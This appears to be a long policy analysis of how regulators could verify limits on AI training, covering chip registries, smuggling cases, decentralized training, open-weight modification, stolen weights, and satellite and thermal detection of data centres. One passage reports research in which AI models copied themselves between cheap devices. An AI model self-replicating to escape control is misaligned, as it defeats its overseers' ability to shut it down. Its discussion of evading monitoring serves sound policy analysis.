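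At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the 96 sites would hold about 15 million H100-equivalents. The world stock has also grown, and if it kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, it would have been close to 50 million by then. On those assumptions, Epoch has located about 30% of the world stock.

Such fast growth would help a new registry. At this rate, half of all AI compute is less than nine months old, so a registry that listed only new chips would cover about 60% of all AI compute after one year and 85% after two. Finding the older, unlisted chips is a separate task.

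The only estimate for smaller sites is an older one, from Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023). Koopmanschap and Barten report it as 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Those sizes correspond to about 10,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. The estimate includes data centres without AI chips. It is probably too low, because it misses many data centres that companies run for themselves and many in China, and it predates the latest years of construction. MIRI's monitoring would begin at 16 H100s, which draw only about 16 kilowatts, well below the estimate's 0.1-megawatt cutoff.

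### How many developers

No public register lists developers by the size of their training runs, so they can only be counted indirectly. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. So no developer is known to have passed 10^27 FLOP, the limit at which two of the proposed bans would apply, though a company could have done so without publishing the figure.

Probably five to ten developers have trained a model at or above California's threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks five leading developers, and a few others may have trained at that scale without disclosing it. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Since many developers release several models, that suggests 10 to 20 developers at the time, and perhaps 15 to 30 now. These are rough guesses, but either list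 is clearly short enough for a regulator to know every developer by name.

Lower thresholds would cover far more. The next table shows how many H100s a developer would need to finish a run in 100 days at 40% of peak speed, and how many clusters of that size the stock of 20.2 million could fill.

| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Clusters the stock could fill |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 70 |
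| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 700 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 7,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 70,000 |

The last column counts the places a monitor might have to rule out. The real number of developers is much smaller, because most owners use their chips for other things. At 10^24, MIRI's limit, universities and mid-sized companies could qualify, so a monitor might have to check many ordinary organizations, as tax authorities do.

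### Smuggling and the law

American export controls are the nearest thing to a real test of chip tracking. They forbid the sale of the best AI chips to China, but prosecutors have described several ways chips got there anyway. In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia (NewKerala's *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling*). In March 2026 it charged three people with illegally sending servers and other AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*, 2026).

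If each H100-equivalent cost about $40,000, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy around 60,000, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in seven weeks. Prosecutors allege that the equipment had gone to China before they brought charges. A monitor hoping to prevent a dangerous training run would need to detect such shipments much sooner.

Known cases of smuggling are also a poor guide to the total, because they leave out the smugglers who weren't caught, so any estimate involves guesswork. Epoch AI has estimated the total, relying mainly on public indictments and journalism for the chips diverted outside China. Its estimate is somewhat higher than those of ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, though the ranges overlap.

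Congress has been working on a response since May 2025, when members introduced the Chip Security Act. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025)). By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, together with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). Eastland reported that congressional leaders cleared all three for the final bill in early December. They were not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

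The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The committee's version gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who expects the auditors can move chips before they arrive. The objection is fair, and the department could meet it by making visits unannounced.

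The bill has a larger gap for anyone who wants to monitor every developer. It covers only chips that leave the United States, but 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up inside the country. A developer in Texas, for example, would not have to tell anyone where its chips were.

### Chips unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have a standard way of finding out whether something is missing from a large stock. They calculate the "material unaccounted for":

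opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a chip registry starts the year with 12 million chips. Factories add 8.5 million and owners scrap 500,000, so there should be 20 million at the end. Inspectors count 19.8 million, which leaves 200,000 chips, or 1%, unaccounted for.

Some of the 200,000 missing chips may be in the hands of a secret developer, but mistakes could also account for all of them, such as broken chips that nobody reported or servers that two inspectors both missed. Which explanation is more likely depends on how accurate the count usually is. If its random error has a standard deviation of 1%, or 200,000 chips, and the monitor raises an alarm when more than 400,000 are missing, the false-alarm rate would be about 2%. But if somebody took 200,000 chips, the monitor would raise an alarm only 16% of the time, and those chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP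 in about two weeks. Lowering the alarm level to 200,000 would raise the detection rate to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 16%.

Plutonium accounting has the same weakness. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year with a 1% error can't account for 80 kilograms, roughly enough for ten bombs.

Chips should be easier to count than plutonium. Plutonium in a processing plant is a liquid or powder that people have to weigh and sample, whereas chips are separate objects with serial numbers, and a careful owner can count them exactly. But the count has to be very accurate, because a developer needs only 0.14% of 20 million H100s to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP in the same time needs about 0.015%, or 2,900 chips, which is close to the "thousands" of chips that Baker and colleagues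 design checks for. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs one chip in 70,000.

Public estimates are far less accurate than that. The million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for are 5% of the stock. Ordinary delays create an even larger gap. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 16 million were in operation, assuming that chips take three months to go from sale to use. The other 4 million would have been in warehouses, on ships or in unfinished buildings.

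A monitor with legal access to sales records and serial numbers could count chips much more accurately than Epoch, which relies on published accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. For new chips, errors well below 1% seem achievable if the registry tracks each chip through assembly and shipping, and owners must prove that chips they report as scrapped really were. Chips sold before the registry opened would be harder to count because the monitor would depend on owners to declare them. If an owner left 30,000 chips out of the opening stock, the yearly totals could still balance.

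## Dangerous work that needs no large data centre

A perfect register of chips would show who could carry out a large training run, but a monitor could still miss a developer who never needs one. This is the strongest objection to the premise that a dangerous system requires scarce inputs that officials can count. Some dangerous work uses little of those inputs: training spread over many small sites, modifying an open-weight model, running stolen weights, and research on better algorithms. Part of the gap is deliberate, because Baker and colleagues left smaller projects out of their checks to avoid intruding on them.

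### Training over many small sites

Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, and data centres have very fast cables for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the standard method would take about 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) over home internet connections. Newer methods require far less data to be exchanged between sites, and small companies and volunteers have used them to train models over the internet.

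In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the largest such run. At least 70 participants contributed, up to 20 at a time, and the organisers expected each to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports training a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, on 330 machines over 40 days, mostly with consumer graphics cards. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a run on 48 single chips in five American data centres. His company stopped it after two days because of the cost, so the run tested the method but did not produce a finished model.

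The compute figures below are estimates based on a standard rule that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 63% of a run in one data centre |
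| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP | About 65% of the speed of chips in one place |

Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known training run. According to *ImportAI 449*, it scores roughly as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023.

The 94.5% figure doesn't account for the model learning less from the same amount of computation when more sites work separately. Going from one site to eight is like cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI extrapolates this to a factor of 6 for 10,000 sites. That corresponds to a penalty of about *N*^0.195 for *N* sites. The next table applies this penalty to a developer who wants to finish in 100 days with only 100 H100s at each site, a size that is hard to spot from outside.

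| Training run | H100s needed at one site | Sites of 100 H100s | H100s needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 4 | 370 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 65 | 6,500 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 20,000 | 2 million |

The last two rows are rough because they extrapolate far beyond the eight sites the pattern is based on. Still, they suggest that spreading out a very large run makes the buildings harder to find, but requires the developer to obtain about four times as many chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP and keep people quiet at 1,100 sites. Spreading out a small run adds little difficulty but also brings little benefit, since about 140 H100s in one building could have trained Covenant-72B in 100 days.

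The computing power used to train models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest training runs. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates continued, but doubts that this will happen this decade because the organisers would struggle to find enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, was fast enough to complete about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is above the EU's threshold but well below what was used to train Grok 4. A network with as much money invested in it as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

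A monitor could easily have watched the public runs. Lidin and colleagues counted their participants from a public blockchain, and Pluralis Research ran the program that admitted machines to its run, so a regulator would have known whom to contact. Registering hardware above MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would just have caught the participants in the Covenant run, because eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s. It would have missed nearly everyone in the Pluralis run. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. If a developer trained in secret on its own scattered chips, the monitor would probably need an informant or a discrepancy in the chip count to find out.

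Large companies also split training between sites, but they are much easier to watch because their large sites and contracts leave plenty of records. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a scenario in which companies build near power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare. Microsoft alone has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion for fibre to connect its data centres, according to an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) recommends using separate terms for training split between a company's sites and training by pools of volunteers, because they raise different problems for governments.

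### Modifying an open-weight model

A developer who continues training an open-weight model doesn't have to repeat the initial training, which takes the most compute. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chat model by training it on 14.8 billion more tokens, about 1.3% of the original amount. Eight H100s could do that in about three weeks. The chat model beat three older ones at following instructions and on a set of mathematics problems.

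More intensive training can also run on scattered machines. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines connected over the internet to train QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, to reason better. This kind of training suits scattered hardware because much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which each machine can do alone. People who modify a model can also train away the refusals its developer built in.

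The monitor would see very little of this. A download looks like thousands of others, and renting eight chips for a few weeks produces an ordinary cloud bill. The monitor's best opportunity comes before the model is released, when it can try modifying the model and test how dangerous the result is.

A modified model's abilities depend on how capable the original was. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years, so a dangerous ability that appears in a monitored developer's model may soon be available to people no one is monitoring.

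Suppose an open model matches a closed one six months after the closed model's release, and the monitor needs two months to confirm the danger. Governments and companies would then have four months to fix vulnerable software or tighten controls on dangerous biological materials. If the monitor could test the closed model three months before its release, they would have seven months. But the lag is an average across many skills, and a specialist could close the gap in one skill much sooner.

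### Stolen and copied weights

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train a model or wait for an open release, and the files can fit on a portable drive. To illustrate the size, the non-profit Open Athena is supporting the Marin project's training of an open model with 535 billion parameters (Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026)). At two bytes per parameter, its weights would take up about a terabyte, and about 14 H100s could hold them in memory.

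Smaller models can run on much less hardware. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers ran an open model with 26 billion parameters on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a page of 500 tokens would take about 21 minutes.

The researchers also tested whether models could copy themselves from one device to the next. GLM-5.2, the only open model that succeeded, reached all eight simulated devices in four out of five trials. The test made breaking into the devices trivial, so Anthropic treats this result as an upper limit on real-world success. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the study's caveat: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". For now, the models that can spread seem too large for such cheap devices.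 Anthropic warned that small models would be capable enough to spread by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

If someone stole a model's weights, a monitor's register would list the developer but not the thief. The first evidence would probably come from the developer, so a monitor should require developers to log who has access to the weights and to report any theft at once. Developers can also slow copying by limiting a data centre's outgoing traffic. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit a second, but about nine days at 10 megabits a second. At the slower rate, the data centre could in principle still send customers about 300,000 tokens of text a second. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

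Copies that spread between household devices would have no central point to switch off, but internet providers could help contain them. Providers did this with Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked machines. When they quarantined customers with infected devices, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune.

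### Research on better algorithms

Research on algorithms needs skilled people but often little hardware. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute (Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*).

The work behind Orion-100B shows how little computing power each experiment in a research programme can need. Between August 2025 and April 2026, Cruz and his colleagues ran more than 700 experiments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then scaled their method up to a model 67 times larger in about a month. Together, the experiments processed almost 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The average experiment used only about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fiftieth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring would begin. Monitoring that checks only the size of each run would miss a research programme like this one.

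Know-how also spreads without any transfer of hardware. Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs, so developers anywhere can learn from them, and the monitor can read them too. If a group kept a discovery to itself, the monitor would have to track the researchers. Of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the two from MIRI include monitoring where researchers work. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether bans on research could slow the fall in compute needs. Such a ban would be very hard to verify, because much of the research happens in people's heads and on ordinary computers.

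Small groups are at a disadvantage because they can't run as many experiments, and some improvements only show their full value in large training runs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. A company with a site like that can test ideas at a scale few others can afford.

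### What watching the large developers can still do

Supporters of monitoring can reply that running many copies of a strong model takes a lot of hardware. They can add that large developers usually reach dangerous capabilities first, and that better security and fewer open releases would slow the spread of those capabilities.

The hardware argument works for very large numbers of copies. If a model uses 23 billion parameters for each token, as Marin's does, and each parameter takes two operations, 10,000 agents producing 50 tokens a second each would need 2.3 × 10^16 operations a second. About 60 H100s could do that at 40% of their peak speed. Chips are usually less efficient at this work, so the real number might be several times higher, but the site would still be small. A million agents would need at least 6,000 H100s and probably tens of thousands, which are much harder to hide. With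 a model of this size, a few racks would probably be enough to run as many agents as attacked Hugging Face.

Household devices are a poor substitute for data-centre chips. The Kimwolf network hijacked more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. If all of them had performed like the boxes in Anthropic's test, together they would have produced about 52,000 tokens a second, which one rack of data-centre chips could probably match. The gap also affects legitimate businesses. Darkbloom pays people to run AI models on their idle Macs, but falling prices at data centres could cut a leading operator's typical earnings to $1.23 a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference*. A criminal might still accept the inefficiency to stay hidden.

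The argument that large developers reach dangerous capabilities first applies most strongly to training over the internet, where the best public model was about three years behind. It also applies to many modified open-weight models, because the original usually comes from a developer that the monitor can know about. Watching that developer gives less reliable early warning of a specialised skill, such as the hacking ability in the security firm's model, because the developer may have had no reason to test for it. A government can limit what its own developers release, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and it may have no say over developers abroad.

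Early notice helps least when someone steals a model, because the thief can have the newest model as soon as its developer does. Protecting the weights is far more useful against theft than counting chips, at least until the thief tries to run the model on a large scale.

Algorithm research is the hardest case for supporters of monitoring to answer. The large developers will probably make most of the important discoveries, but counting their chips would not reveal them. If a small group found a way to train a dangerous system with a hundredth of the usual compute, it could stay below the legal thresholds, and people might get no warning from an earlier system at a monitored company.

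## Finding data centres that nobody has declared

If an owner kept 30,000 H100s off the chip register, the chips would still draw about 30 megawatts and give off as much heat. A monitor who couldn't trace them through records could look for the building instead. Independent researchers already locate large AI data centres from satellite images and public documents, though mostly in the United States and mostly where the companies weren't trying to hide them.

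### What shows from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group builds its public catalogue of large AI data centres. A search often starts with a news report, company announcement or other tip, which may name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts searched satellite images of the area and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon data centre in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

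From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, so analysts rely on the equipment around it:

- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the walls.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the building and may have exhaust stacks.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually a grey slab covered in electrical equipment, but in China it is often inside a building, with only the cables visible.

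A factory might have one of these, but the combination is unusual.

Permits give details that images can't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit for them. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and sometimes the owner's name, the address and blueprints. Backup capacity is often close to the site's peak demand, although this is less reliable for the largest sites. Outside the United States, analysts may find no permits online at all.

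These methods have found a lot in a short time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a catalogue of 13 American sites. By December 2026, Epoch estimated that the catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI compute in operation, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The remaining compute isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Epoch warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together provide significant compute.

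### Estimating the power of one site

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* applies the method to a Texas campus of eight buildings, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Satellite images showed rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which the analysts identified as air-cooled chillers, machines that take heat out of the cooling water and blow it into the air. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch had worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type and its fans. It then uses two formulas:

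IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to that of its computing equipment. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

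Epoch puts each Abilene building at 103 megawatts of IT power, which implies 144 megawatts in total if the ratio of total power to IT power is 1.4. Six estimates of the total, some from company reports and some from the cooling and chip models, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six buildings with a combined 618 megawatts were ready, exactly 103 each. This supports the estimate but isn't an independent test of the cooling model, because Crusoe, the site's developer, had already reported the figure for each building.

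Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch's analysts once treated the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin as cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Estimating computing capacity from power also requires knowing the type of chip, because a megawatt supports far more computing with new chips than with old ones. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* assigns every building at the Nebraska site the same 79 megawatts of IT power. But it estimates that the first, which opened in 2024, has 40,000 H100-equivalents, and that the third, which Epoch believes opened in mid-2026, has 111,000. The analysts can't see the chips, so they infer the type from what Google was acquiring at the time. A monitor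 with a chip register could check that guess, but only for chips on the register.

### Why construction gives a site away

At Abilene, land clearing began at the end of May 2024, and the first building was running about 16 months later. During that time, a monitor could have watched the roof go on and the chillers arrive.

The evidence became much weaker once a building looked finished. In September 2025 the analysts judged the first building was in use partly because cars were parked neatly beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded its neighbour. By March 2026 the third and fourth buildings looked complete, but few cars stood next to them. In April Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operating, enough for only two buildings, so Epoch estimated the next two started in May. Epoch dated the last two buildings to November by assuming they would take as long as an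 earlier one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed construction at a second site, a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Still, the images gave an outsider a better idea of progress than the press releases did.

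A data centre is easier to see while it is being built. Clearing land changes a large area, so it shows up even in free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, where each pixel covers 10 metres by 10 metres. Ajman's planned footprint of 100,000 square metres would fill 1,000 of those pixels. Before the roof goes on, the foundations can also show where the rows of computer racks will stand. Once the roof is on, the outside barely changes, and nearby vehicles show only that somebody is probably at work.

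A monitor who misses the construction can examine it later if someone has kept the images, as the Ajman analyst did. A government could therefore photograph industrial areas regularly and check a building's history once it had reason for suspicion. Archived images are less useful for finding a small data centre in an existing building, where there may be no land clearing or new foundations to see.

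The Federation's study covers only two sites, Ajman and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and the analyst knew where both were before starting, so it can't provide a detection rate. The analyst doubts that satellite images are well suited to finding data centres from scratch, even very large ones, because the buildings can look too generic. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also started from known addresses and used images to confirm them. It warns that images can be out of date and that an address may lead to the wrong building on a campus.

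A blind search would also be expensive at commercial prices, which start at about $15 per square kilometre. One pass over a country the size of China, about 9.6 million square kilometres, would cost at least $144 million, and sharper images can cost more than ten times as much. Governments with their own satellites would not pay those prices, and anyone could use the free images to narrow the search. But a person or a program would still have to tell the data centres from other buildings.

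### The smallest site that can be found

In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that tries to find undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that his classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate. A method that found 30% of small sites would miss all four about a quarter of the time. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's real limit could lie anywhere in that range.

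The physical reasons to expect a limit are stronger than the statistical ones. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible cooling changes as a site shrinks. The last column of the table shows the largest training run that each site could complete in 100 days if its chips were H100s running at 40% of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears | Run in 100 days |
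|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP |

Cooling towers release heat by evaporating water, and they make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of big towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is suspicious.

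A site a tenth of that size doesn't need cooling towers. An air-cooled chiller can remove very roughly a megawatt of heat, so one or two are enough, about as many as a hospital might have. Abilene also uses air-cooled chillers, but it has far too many to be mistaken for a hospital. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and has cooling equipment like that of an ordinary shop or office.

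Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They admit that the 10,000 figure rests on one open study. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

The limit can also fail for larger sites. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet according to Epoch one can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

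As chips improve, a monitor whose detection limit stays at 10 megawatts will also miss larger and larger training runs, because satellites detect signs of heat rather than computing. On Epoch's figures for Omaha, 10 megawatts of IT power supported about 5,000 H100-equivalents in the building that opened in 2024, and would support about 38,000 in the one Epoch expects to open in January 2028. Those 38,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, in about 11 weeks.

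### What each method needs

Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods partly by whether the suspected country must agree to them. This matters as much as accuracy, because a government hiding a data centre can refuse to cooperate.

| Method | What it needs | What it shows best | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | No permission | Land clearing, large cooling equipment | Cloud, small sites, anything indoors |
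| Aircraft and drones | Access to the airspace | Fine detail, views from the side | The country can refuse, and the inside stays hidden |
| Electricity records | The utility's help | Heavy use that hardly varies | Factories look similar, and some sites generate their own power |
| Thermal imaging | No permission from orbit, airspace for drones | Whether a building is running | Heat doesn't reveal what the chips are computing |
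| Ground sensors | Access near the site | Underground activity | Too local for a wide search |

Aerial photographs can be detailed enough to show that a company has exceeded its permits. In Memphis, opponents commissioned a flight that photographed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, while xAI's permits covered 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October 2025 shows 12. A country that wanted to keep a site secret would not allow such a flight.

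Electricity records are useful because most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays almost flat. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also have almost flat demand. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A 10-megawatt AI site would be well within the range of sizes of these mines. A monitor looking for sites as small as 0.1 megawatts would have to consider millions of ordinary businesses.

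Sites with their own power plants may not appear in the utility's records. On-site generation isn't necessarily a sign of secrecy, since Abilene has gas turbines on site. Private generation adds cost, and turbines can make a site easier to see from above. That is a good reason to use electricity records together with images, as Koopmanschap and Barten recommend.

If satellites would find half of hidden data centres and electricity records would find 40%, the two together would find 70%, provided their failures were unrelated. But an owner careful enough to evade one method may well try to evade the other, so the real figure could be closer to 50%.

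Thermal imaging can help when a building looks finished but may not be running. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay at a nearly constant temperature all day because their chips and cooling never stop. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone's thermal check of a 50-megawatt building at the Vineland Data Center in March 2026. All the rooftop cooling was installed and the reported start date was October 2025, but the report concludes from the thermal images that the building was not operating.

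SynMax also argues that the heat exchangers show whether a site is running AI work or merely has its power switched on. This is plausible, since busy chips produce much more heat, but other heavy computing would produce heat too. The satellite company SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that it can detect the day a site starts up. Both companies have a commercial interest in the method.

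The main obstacle to finding data centres from orbit is the lack of detail in the images. SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, has a best resolution of 3.5 metres, according to the Federation's study. Epoch's analysts prefer visible images at 30 centimetres or better for counting the fans on a cooling unit. A HotSat-2 pixel covers about 136 times the area of a pixel at that resolution. The satellite may show that a large building is warm, but it can't show the fans, which analysts use to estimate how much power the building uses.

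Ground sensors can pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals from equipment hidden from satellites, including equipment underground. They have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspected site but can't be used to search a whole country.

### When the owner is hiding it

Almost all the evidence so far concerns sites whose owners made no serious effort to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult, but they say the uncertainty is large and the subject needs more research.

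A site in this range with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. A monitor could therefore search a country thoroughly and still miss someone training a model as large as some of the most advanced ones. The search would still make concealment slower and more expensive. If the chip count were accurate, the monitor would also know roughly how many chips were missing, and so how large a hidden site could be.

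Remote sensing is much less reliable for finding data centres below 10,000 H100-equivalents, even when the owner makes no effort to hide them. A site with 2,900 H100s could complete a run at Europe's threshold in 100 days and would draw around 3 megawatts, about as much as the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed. A run at 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban, would need a site of only 0.3 megawatts. Satellites can therefore help enforce limits on very large training runs, but enforcing stricter limits would depend much more on chip registers and on people who know about the sites.

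Hidden chips could also be inside a data centre that the monitor already knows about. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify the design of nuclear facilities. Inspectors of data centres could check for concealed rooms. They could also ask suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment about orders that don't match any declared site. Baker and colleagues think satellite images help most when inspectors can visit a suspicious building. Without the right to visit, the monitor may not be able to tell whether the building holds AI chips, bank servers or a cryptocurrency mine.

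### Who is using the building

Finding a data centre doesn't show which developer is using it, because one company may operate the building, another may own the chips and a third may rent them. Outsiders know about OpenAI's role at Abilene because the companies announced it. At Omaha, Epoch is confident that Google owns the chips but describes Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, as only a "speculative" user.

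Rental deals are often secret, and a customer can occupy part of a building or move to another one without changing anything visible from outside. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch telling readers that "even if we have a perfect analysis of a data center," Epoch may not know who uses the site or how much of it they use. A monitor can work out the whole building's power from its cooling equipment, but not how the chips are divided among customers. To find that out, the monitor would need the operator's customer records or help from somebody who had seen them.

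## What intelligence services can learn, and how they go wrong

Intelligence services look for people who know things that satellite photographs cannot show, such as an employee who handles a data centre's accounts and knows which developers rent its chips. They also intercept messages, break into computers and read public information. With these methods they might find a hidden AI project too small for satellites to notice. But they have made serious mistakes about secret weapons programmes, both missing real ones and reporting one that did not exist.

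### What each source can add

Informants are useful because large projects need many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers publicly credited for three models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as maintenance staff and suppliers.

If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of telling an outsider within a year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table uses an invented value of 0.5% for *p*.

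| People who know | Chance that at least one tells within a year |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 287 | 76% |
| 529 | 93% |
| 1,254 | 99.8% |

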